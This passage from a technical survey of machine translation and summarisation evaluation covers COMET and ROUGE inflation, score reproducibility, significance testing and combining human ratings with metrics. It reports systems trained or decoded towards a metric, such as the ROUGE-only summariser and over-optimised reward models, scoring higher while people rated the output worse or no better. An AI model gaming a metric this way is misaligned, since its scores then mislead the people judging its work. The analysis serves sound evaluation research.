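Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy-hunyuan-MT's high automatic scores may come from its training. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote several translations, xCOMET-XXL and an LLM judge scored them, and training made the high-scoring ones more likely. The developers did not report using MBR decoding or QE reranking, so the contest's best-known case of inflated scores provides little evidence about decoders.

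Two versions of Cohere's Command A allow a closer comparison. The organisers ran the ordinary model themselves, and another entry, CommandA-WMT, added training on preferred translations, MBR decoding and a reasoning step. People rated both in seven language pairs that had usable translations. In the automatic ranking, 1 is best:

| Language pair | Automatic rank, ordinary | Automatic rank, WMT version | People, ordinary | People, WMT version |
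|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English–Korean (MQM) | 6.0 | 2.9 | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

The adapted version had the better automatic rank in every language pair. Human raters ranked it clearly higher in three pairs and clearly lower in two, and the two versions' ranks overlapped for Italian and Korean. Its rank probably collapsed in Arabic because it wrote Modern Standard Arabic, as several systems did. Even this comparison can't separate the effect of MBR decoding from the effects of the extra training and the reasoning step.

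Results for other entries are mixed. Laniqo, which was built on EuroLLM-9B, had a better automatic rank than that model for English–Italian (7.6 against 15.2) but a lower human score (53.4 against 56.6). Algharb, a 14-billion-parameter system that also used MBR decoding and QE, was the only system ranked first by humans for English–Chinese, although automatic metrics had rated it well below Shy-hunyuan-MT.

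Lavie and colleagues approached the problem from the other side. They removed the systems likely to have been tuned towards metrics, which left mainly general language models and public translation services, and recalculated each metric's SPA:

| Metric | All systems | Without tuned systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| Sentinel-cand | 0.572 | 0.684 |
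| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |

COMET-22 shows a rise and chrF does not, which fits the explanation that tuning had distorted the learned metrics. But the largest rise in the table is for sentinel-cand, which uses only the translation and was an unlikely target for tuning. Perhaps the tuned systems' translations were more fluent than accurate, as Gemini's were when its output was chosen with a single metric, so fluency became a better guide to quality once those systems were removed.

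The change in the set of systems could also explain part of the rise, because the removed systems differed from the others in size, training data and specialisation. Some used metrics in training, some in decoding and some in both. Isolating the effect of decoding would require running the same trained model with and without the metric and having people rate both outputs, as Kovacs et al. did.

For its 2026 contest, WMT planned to have people rate every submitted system except obvious outliers, instead of letting automatic scores decide.

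### Training translation models on COMET

A metric from the COMET family can also supply the reward in training. One such method, MT-Zero-R1, trains Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues reproduced it with COMETKiwi-XL as the reward and tested the results on English–Chinese:

| Model | BLEU | chrF++ | xCOMET | MetricX (sign reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, untrained | 35.2 | 29.7 | 73.6 | −3.10 |
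| 7 billion, COMETKiwi reward | 27.8 | 24.0 | 78.0 | −2.43 |
| 3 billion, untrained | 30.4 | 26.3 | 70.9 | −3.50 |
| 3 billion, COMETKiwi reward | 22.9 | 20.3 | 69.8 | −3.97 |
| 3 billion, COMETKiwi and BLEU | 34.3 | 28.1 | 72.0 | −3.50 |

"Untrained" means without reinforcement learning. For the 7-billion model, learned and lexical metrics diverged, as they often do. The 3-billion model got worse on all four metrics, so training on the reward must have introduced faults that lowered its scores even on metrics related to the reward. Adding BLEU to the reward prevented this. Nobody rated these translations, so the 7-billion result is ambiguous.

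Direct Quality Optimization, a gentler method, has been evaluated by people. It uses a quality estimation (QE) model instead of human judges to decide which of two translations is better, then trains the translation model to prefer that one. The paper's abstract in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025) reports that both automatic metrics and human evaluation confirmed an improvement. The automatic scores rose even for languages left out of the extra training. Because that training could not directly fit the translation model to the QE model's errors in those languages, some of the gain there is likely to be general.

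### Optimising summaries for ROUGE

Researchers had met the same problem in summarisation some years earlier. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained one summariser to reproduce reference summaries, another by reinforcement learning with ROUGE as the reward, and a third on both objectives. Five people rated each model's summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles from 1 to 10:

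| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| References only | 38.3 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE only | 41.2 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE score wrote by far the least readable summaries. Their words matched the references, but some summaries broke down into sentence fragments. Training on both objectives lowered the ROUGE-1 score by 1.3 points and produced the summaries that people liked best. Optimising for ROUGE therefore helped as long as the other objective kept the text readable.

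In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues sampled many summaries of each Reddit post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. Human preference for the chosen summaries soon stopped rising as the number of samples grew. It peaked at a much lower level than when the researchers chose summaries using a reward model trained on people's comparisons.

ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with raters on about 57 percent of pairs from models trained on reference summaries, but on only about 50 percent, no better than chance, for pairs from a model trained on human preferences. When the researchers optimised a summariser too strongly towards the reward model, the predicted scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less.

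## How scores are computed, tested and reported

COMET and ROUGE scores for the same translations or summaries can vary with the software and its settings. Even when researchers score two decoders the same way, a statistically significant gap may be too small for people to notice. In the WMT25 data, the COMET-22 lead needed for a significant difference in human ratings was about four times the lead needed for a significant difference in COMET-22 scores.

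### COMET versions and precision

Zouhar and colleagues scored one commercial system's 2023 translations with COMET-22 under two versions of Unbabel's COMET package. Python 3.7, which is outdated, supports the package only up to version 1.1.2, so the usual installation command installs an old version on computers that still run Python 3.7.

| Package version | English–German | English–Chinese | German–English | Chinese–English |
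|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1.2 | 0.796 | 0.911 | 0.851 | 0.795 |
| 2.2.2 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.855 | 0.803 |

The old package scores English–German 0.041 too low and English–Chinese 0.049 too high, so no fixed correction can convert one set of scores into the other. If a researcher compared a published greedy decoding score from the old package with a beam search score from the new one, beam search would appear to gain about 0.04 on English–German even if both methods produced the same translations.

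COMET normally computes with 32-bit numbers. Using fewer bits saves memory and time, which makes it attractive for MBR decoding. With 16-bit numbers, the average scores stayed the same to three decimal places, and scoring on a graphics card took 8 to 51 percent less time.

Running COMET-22 with 8-bit numbers on an ordinary processor raised the average English–German score from 0.822 to 0.852, but pairwise accuracy against human ratings fell from 0.885 to 0.385, meaning that the metric ordered most pairs of systems wrongly. Accuracy also dropped sharply in the other three translation directions, for example from 0.901 to 0.516 for German–English. The change saved less than a fifth of the computing time. The COMET package doesn't offer 8-bit scoring by default, so this error should be rare, but a reader couldn't detect it from the higher scores.

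Readers can't always tell which COMET model produced a score. Zouhar and colleagues checked 417 papers from 2021 to 2024 that reported COMET results in a table, and found that 50 of them (12 percent) didn't specify the model. Most of the nearly 1,000 papers that used COMET cited only the original 2020 paper, which doesn't describe the later models.

The program sacreCOMET produces a short signature to print next to the scores. For COMET-22 it could be `Python3.11.8|Comet2.2.2|fp32|wmt22-comet-da`, which gives the versions of Python and the COMET package, the precision (32-bit) and the model. The program detects the software versions, while the user enters the model and precision. Two scores with the same signature come from the same scoring procedure. To compare decoders, readers also need each decoder's settings, the number of samples, any metric used to choose the output, and how empty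 outputs were handled.

Averages over several language pairs can mislead even when the signatures are identical. Suppose decoder A leads decoder B by 0.002 in four language pairs and trails by 0.015 in a fifth. B then has the higher average, although A scores higher in four of the five pairs. Zouhar and colleagues suggest reporting how many language pairs each decoder wins as well as the average.

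### ROUGE packages

ROUGE has similar problems, although its formulas are simple. *CiteBench* (2022) rebuilt earlier systems that write citation texts for scientific papers, and replaced one ROUGE package with another in the process. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L rose by about 3 points, six times the usual lead of a new summariser over its predecessor. The scores rose mainly because only one package reduced words to their stems by default.

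Three settings are especially easy to overlook:

- **Stemming.** If the reference is "storms closed two bridges" and the candidate is "storm closes two bridges", ROUGE-1 is 0.50 without stemming and 1.0 with it.
- **Tokenisation**, the rule for splitting text into words. If the reference is "a 20-year sentence" and the candidate is "a sentence of 20 years", ROUGE-1 is 0.50 when "20-year" counts as one word and 0.67 when the program splits it at the hyphen.
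- **Sentence splitting.** The summary version of ROUGE-L needs to know where sentences end. If a program looks for line breaks and the summary has none, it treats the whole summary as one sentence. That would lower the score of the earlier two-sentence summary about the council's budget from 0.67 to 0.33.

In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) reviewed more than two thousand papers that used ROUGE. Most of these papers left out settings needed to reproduce their scores, and many used unofficial packages with programming errors that produce wrong scores.

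If a study scores all its decoders with the same package, a wrong setting affects all of them, though not always equally. Stemming, for example, raises a decoder's score more if its word endings differ more often from the reference's. Comparing a new score with one from another paper is riskier.

### Copied scores and missing tests

*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared at least two translation systems. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40 percent of papers compared their results with scores copied from earlier work. In 38.5 percent, the systems also differed in their data or its preparation, so the scores could not isolate the effect of the new method.

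Statistical significance tests became less common over the same decade, peaking at 65 percent of papers in 2011 and falling sharply after 2016. Papers that copy scores cannot in practice run a test, because a test requires both systems' outputs. About 74 percent of papers used BLEU without another metric or human ratings, rising to 82 percent for 2019 and 2020. In those two years, 38 papers (17.4 percent) had all the faults: BLEU as the only measure, no significance test, copied scores, no standard scoring program and different data.

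To show why scores copied from other papers may not be comparable, Marie and colleagues rescored one Japanese–English system's output after preparing the text in different ways. Standardising the punctuation and splitting the text into words more aggressively raised BLEU from 25.5 to 27.8, although the translations were the same. The chrF score rose only from 0.536 to 0.541 on a scale from 0 to 1.

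The audit only covers papers from before COMET became the usual metric, so its percentages may not describe current papers. Its findings on data preparation also matter less for decoder comparisons, which should run every decoder on the same trained model.

### Two tests for two decoders

A significance test estimates how easily one decoder's lead over another could be due to the choice of inputs. Both common tests are paired, meaning they compare the two decoders' scores on the same inputs. For example, if decoder A's score minus decoder B's is 0.03, 0.02, −0.01 and 0.04 on four segments, A leads by 0.02 on average.

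Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, describes paired bootstrap resampling:

1. Score both decoders' outputs on the same $n$ inputs.
2. Draw $n$ inputs at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Keep both decoders' scores for each.
3. Compute both decoders' scores on this new set and record which is ahead.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times. If A is ahead in at least 95 percent of the sets, conclude that A scores higher at the 95 percent level.

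With four segments there are only 256 possible draws. Decoder A is ahead in 247 of them, or 96.5 percent, so it passes.

The permutation test, also called approximate randomisation, swaps the two decoders' scores on randomly chosen inputs. It is the test used in soft pairwise accuracy (SPA). If the decoders were equivalent, either could have produced either output, so the swaps should make no systematic difference. Riezler and Maxwell (2005), in *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT*, compute the p-value as $(c+1)/(R+1)$, where $R$ is the number of repetitions and $c$ is the number in which the difference after swapping is at least as large as the actual one.

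Four segments allow 16 combinations of swaps, all of which can be checked. Two combinations give A a lead of at least 0.02, so the p-value is 2/16, or 0.125, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. Counting equally large leads for B would double the p-value. Even if A had won all four segments, the p-value would have been 1/16, or 0.0625. Bootstrapping the same four numbers gives a much more confident conclusion because it involves treating them as representative of all inputs.

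Riezler and Maxwell found the same tendency on real data. They built essentially equivalent translation systems and compared one with five others on 2,000 sentences. At a strict significance level of 0.015, three of the five differences were significant under the bootstrap and none under the permutation test. The choice of test usually matters less than this result suggests. The blog post *Statistical significance testing* (2020) cites earlier work in which several tests, including these two, seemed to lead to the same conclusions for translation. SacreBLEU, the standard program for BLEU and chrF, has included both tests since version 2.0.

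A large score difference can also fail these tests. Marie and colleagues replaced one sentence of a system's output with the same token repeated 10,000 times, a fault like the loops that some decoders produce. BLEU fell by 6.8 points, but the bootstrap test found no significant difference. About 37 percent of bootstrap sets leave out the altered sentence, which makes the two outputs identical in those sets. The original output can therefore score higher in only about 63 percent of sets, too few for a significant difference. The systems don't differ on typical inputs, but the fault would still matter to a user who received that sentence.

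Comparing many decoders in pairs raises the risk of false positives. Seven decoders form 21 pairs. If all seven were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level would be $1 - 0.95^{21}$, or 66 percent. The tests aren't independent because they share decoders, but the risk is still high. A simple and cautious remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of pairs, which gives 0.0024 here.

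### Inputs, random samples and power

Random sampling adds a second source of variation to the choice of inputs. Let $\sigma_{\text{input}}$ be how much the true difference between two decoders varies across inputs, and $\sigma_{\text{sample}}$ how much random sampling adds to the difference on one input. With $n$ inputs and $K$ samples for each, the standard error of the average difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{input}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{sample}}^2}{nK}}$$

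If the two standard deviations are 0.04 and 0.06 on the COMET scale (invented figures), the results are:

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 500 inputs, 1 sample each | 0.0032 |
| 500 inputs, 5 samples each | 0.0022 |
| 2,500 inputs, 1 sample each | 0.0014 |

Drawing more samples per input makes a comparison more precise, but adding new inputs helps more because it reduces the variation between inputs as well as the variation between samples. A paired test on a single run already accounts for both, as long as the decoder samples independently for each input. With several samples per input, researchers should average the scores for each input and then resample the inputs. Treating five samples for each of 500 inputs as 2,500 separate inputs would give a standard error of 0.0014 instead of 0.0022 and lead to too many significant differences.

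Neighbouring sentences cause a similar error because they share a topic and style. Koehn split 30,000 sentences into 100 test sets of 300. One system's BLEU ranged from 21 to 37 when each set was a block of consecutive sentences, but only from 27 to 31 when each set drew sentences from across the collection. Resampling whole documents is safer when a test set consists of a few long documents.

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. In Koehn's experiment, one system scored 2.0 BLEU points higher over the full set of 30,000 sentences, but the bootstrap detected a significant difference in only 65 of the 100 small test sets, so its power was about 65 percent.

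Human evaluations often have less statistical power, because they cover fewer segments and the ratings are noisy. Suppose decoder A is truly 2 points better on a scale from 0 to 100, and the difference on single segments has a standard deviation of 20. With 200 rated segments, a one-sided test at the 0.05 level would detect the difference 41 percent of the time. Reaching 80 percent would take about 620 segments. A non-significant result from the smaller study would be weak evidence that the decoders are equally good, while a significant result would exaggerate the difference, since the observed lead has to exceed 2.3 points to pass the test.

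### Significant for the metric or for people

A significance test on COMET scores shows only whether the same decoder would probably score higher on other inputs of the same kind. If COMET is biased towards that decoder's wording, a larger test set makes the resulting score difference more statistically significant. Similarly, a half-point difference in ROUGE can be highly significant even though ROUGE's correlation with human ratings is near zero for systems with such close scores.

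In WMT's 2020 results for Japanese–English, the NiuTrans system scored 1.1 BLEU points higher than Tohoku-AIP-NTT, a significant difference, but their chrF scores did not differ significantly. Human raters ranked Tohoku-AIP-NTT first.

For WMT25, Lavie and colleagues estimated how large a gap has to be for each kind of significance. They tested every pair of systems twice, once on the human ratings and once on the metric's scores. They then fitted curves that predict the probability of a significant result from the size of the metric gap. These gaps correspond to a probability of 80 percent:

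| Metric | Significant on the metric | Significant in human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.0046 | 0.048 |
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 1.5 | 6.1 |

For most of these metrics, the second gap is three to four times as large as the first. For COMETKiwi it is ten times as large, which is unsurprising because COMETKiwi ranked the 2025 systems little better than chance.

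The figures pool 14 language pairs. With more rated segments, smaller differences would become significant, so 0.017 isn't a fixed limit on what people can notice. Lavie and colleagues warn against using the thresholds in place of significance tests or human evaluation.

### Interpreting a gap of 0.008

Another approach is to estimate how often people agree with a metric about which system is better, given the size of the gap. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, did this with 6,530 pairs of systems that Microsoft had evaluated with human raters. They sorted the pairs by metric gap, calculated the share of agreement among the 300 pairs closest to each gap, and fitted a smooth curve. The table gives the gap needed for each level of agreement, with the COMET figures converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

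| Metric | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.0035 | 0.0056 | 0.0071 | 0.0094 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.0033 | 0.0053 | 0.0067 | 0.0085 |
| chrF | 1.00 | 1.63 | 2.12 | 3.05 |
| BLEU | 1.39 | 2.34 | 3.35 | never |

Suppose beam search scores 0.850 on COMET-22 and greedy decoding scores 0.842, a gap of 0.008. This is almost twice the 0.0041 threshold in the WMT25 table, so a test on the COMET scores would probably find it significant. It is less than half the 0.017 needed for an 80 percent chance of a significant difference in human ratings, so the chance here is lower. On the curve from Kocmi and colleagues, a gap of 0.008 corresponds to about 87 percent agreement between COMET and human raters on which system is better.

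These results are compatible, because people can prefer the decoder that COMET scores higher, but by a margin too small for a human study to confirm. The 87 percent figure is probably too high for current systems, though. COMET-22 ordered 78.6 percent of all pairs correctly in the Microsoft data but 70.1 percent in WMT25, and almost none of the Microsoft systems were large language models.

The size of the test set changes the p-value but not this estimate. If the difference between the decoders has a standard deviation of 0.05 across segments, a gap of 0.008 has a one-sided p-value of 0.055 with 100 segments and far below 0.001 with 1,000. When Kocmi and colleagues drew test sets of increasing size from WMT data, the average gap stayed about the same while the p-value fell, although gaps on fewer than 500 segments varied a lot. A test therefore helps rule out chance, but the size of the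 gap is a better guide to whether people would agree.

Agreement between BLEU and human judgement also depends on how closely the systems are related. A gap of 2 BLEU points matched human judgement about 90 percent of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55 percent of the time when the systems were unrelated. For two decoders on one model, the 90 percent figure is plausible only if the change of decoder doesn't systematically shift the wording, for example between two similar beam widths. When the wording does shift, BLEU can favour beam search over MBR output that professional translators prefer, as it did in *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*.

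### Why thresholds fail when the metric chose the output

The curves assume that a metric gap reflects quality as much as it did in the data used to fit them. Metric interference breaks this assumption by raising the score more than the quality.

The thresholds can fail badly, as they did in the English–Chinese experiment by Pombal and colleagues. Choosing outputs with COMET-22 raised the COMET-22 score by 0.012 over greedy decoding but lowered chrF by 3.5 points. The first change corresponds to more than 90 percent agreement that the new output is better, and the second to more than 90 percent agreement that it is worse. In Kovacs et al.'s study of Gemini's translations, choosing outputs with COMET-22 raised the COMET-22 score by 0.022, above the 95 percent threshold of 0.0153, but human raters saw no general improvement.

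Raising the threshold would not solve this, because the inflation depends on the number of candidates, how much they differ and which errors the metric misses. Each decoder would need its own threshold, and finding it would require human ratings. Kocmi and colleagues advise against evaluating MBR output with the metric that selected it.

### Combining a few human ratings with many metric scores

Human ratings can also correct the metric. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, call their method prediction-powered evaluation. People rate both decoders' outputs on a random subset of the inputs, and the metric scores the outputs on all of them. Let $\bar h$ be the average human difference between the decoders on the rated inputs, and $\bar m_{\text{rated}}$ and $\bar m_{\text{unrated}}$ the average metric differences on the two groups of inputs. The estimate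 of the true human difference is

$$\hat\delta = \bar h + \lambda\,(\bar m_{\text{unrated}} - \bar m_{\text{rated}})$$

where $\lambda$ converts metric units into human rating points and sets how much weight the metric gets. Suppose people put decoder A ahead by 1.0 point on 100 rated segments. COMET-22 puts it ahead by 0.010 on those segments but by only 0.006 on 1,000 others. This suggests that the rated segments happened to favour A. With $\lambda = 200$, the estimate falls to $1.0 + 200 \times (0.006 - 0.010) = 0.2$ points.

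A constant bias in the metric does not affect the estimate. If COMET overrated A by 0.02 on every segment, both metric averages would rise by 0.02 and the correction would stay the same. For a fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is unbiased however biased the metric is. In principle, this also holds when a decoder uses the metric to choose its output, because the metric's scores are inflated on rated and unrated segments alike.

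The benefit depends on $\rho$, the correlation between human and metric differences on individual segments. With the best $\lambda$ and far more unrated than rated segments, the number of human ratings needed falls by a fraction of about $\rho^2$. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it by 25 percent, so 75 rated segments would give the same precision as 100 without the metric. A correlation of 0.2 reduces it by only 4 percent.

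Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 segments with human ratings and 800 without, and compared the estimates with the difference over all the ratings. The LLM judge GEMBA on its own gave very narrow 95 percent confidence intervals that contained the true difference only about 30 percent of the time. Combining GEMBA with human ratings raised this to nearly 95 percent, with intervals still narrower than those from human ratings alone. MetricX narrowed the intervals much more than BLEU did.

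They also recommend having people rate both systems on the same inputs. Using different inputs for each system increased the variance of the combined estimate by 11 to 167 percent on average, depending on the dataset.

The method requires the rated inputs to be a random sample of the inputs of interest. WMT's 2025 ratings would need an adjustment, since raters saw only the texts on which translations differed most. System scores must also be averages of segment scores, so the method can't be used with the usual forms of BLEU and chrF. In practice, researchers have to estimate $\lambda$ from the same few ratings, which can make the intervals slightly too narrow. With very small samples, the standard test produced too many false positives. A permutation version was more reliable, but it assumes that the differences are symmetrically distributed around their average.

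The experiments compared separate translation systems, and the metric may reduce the number of human ratings needed by less when the decoders use the same model. Kovacs et al. found only weak segment-level agreement between metrics and raters across different selections of Gemini's translations. If the correlation between metric differences and rating differences is similarly weak, the metric will only slightly reduce the number of ratings needed, but the estimate will still be unbiased.
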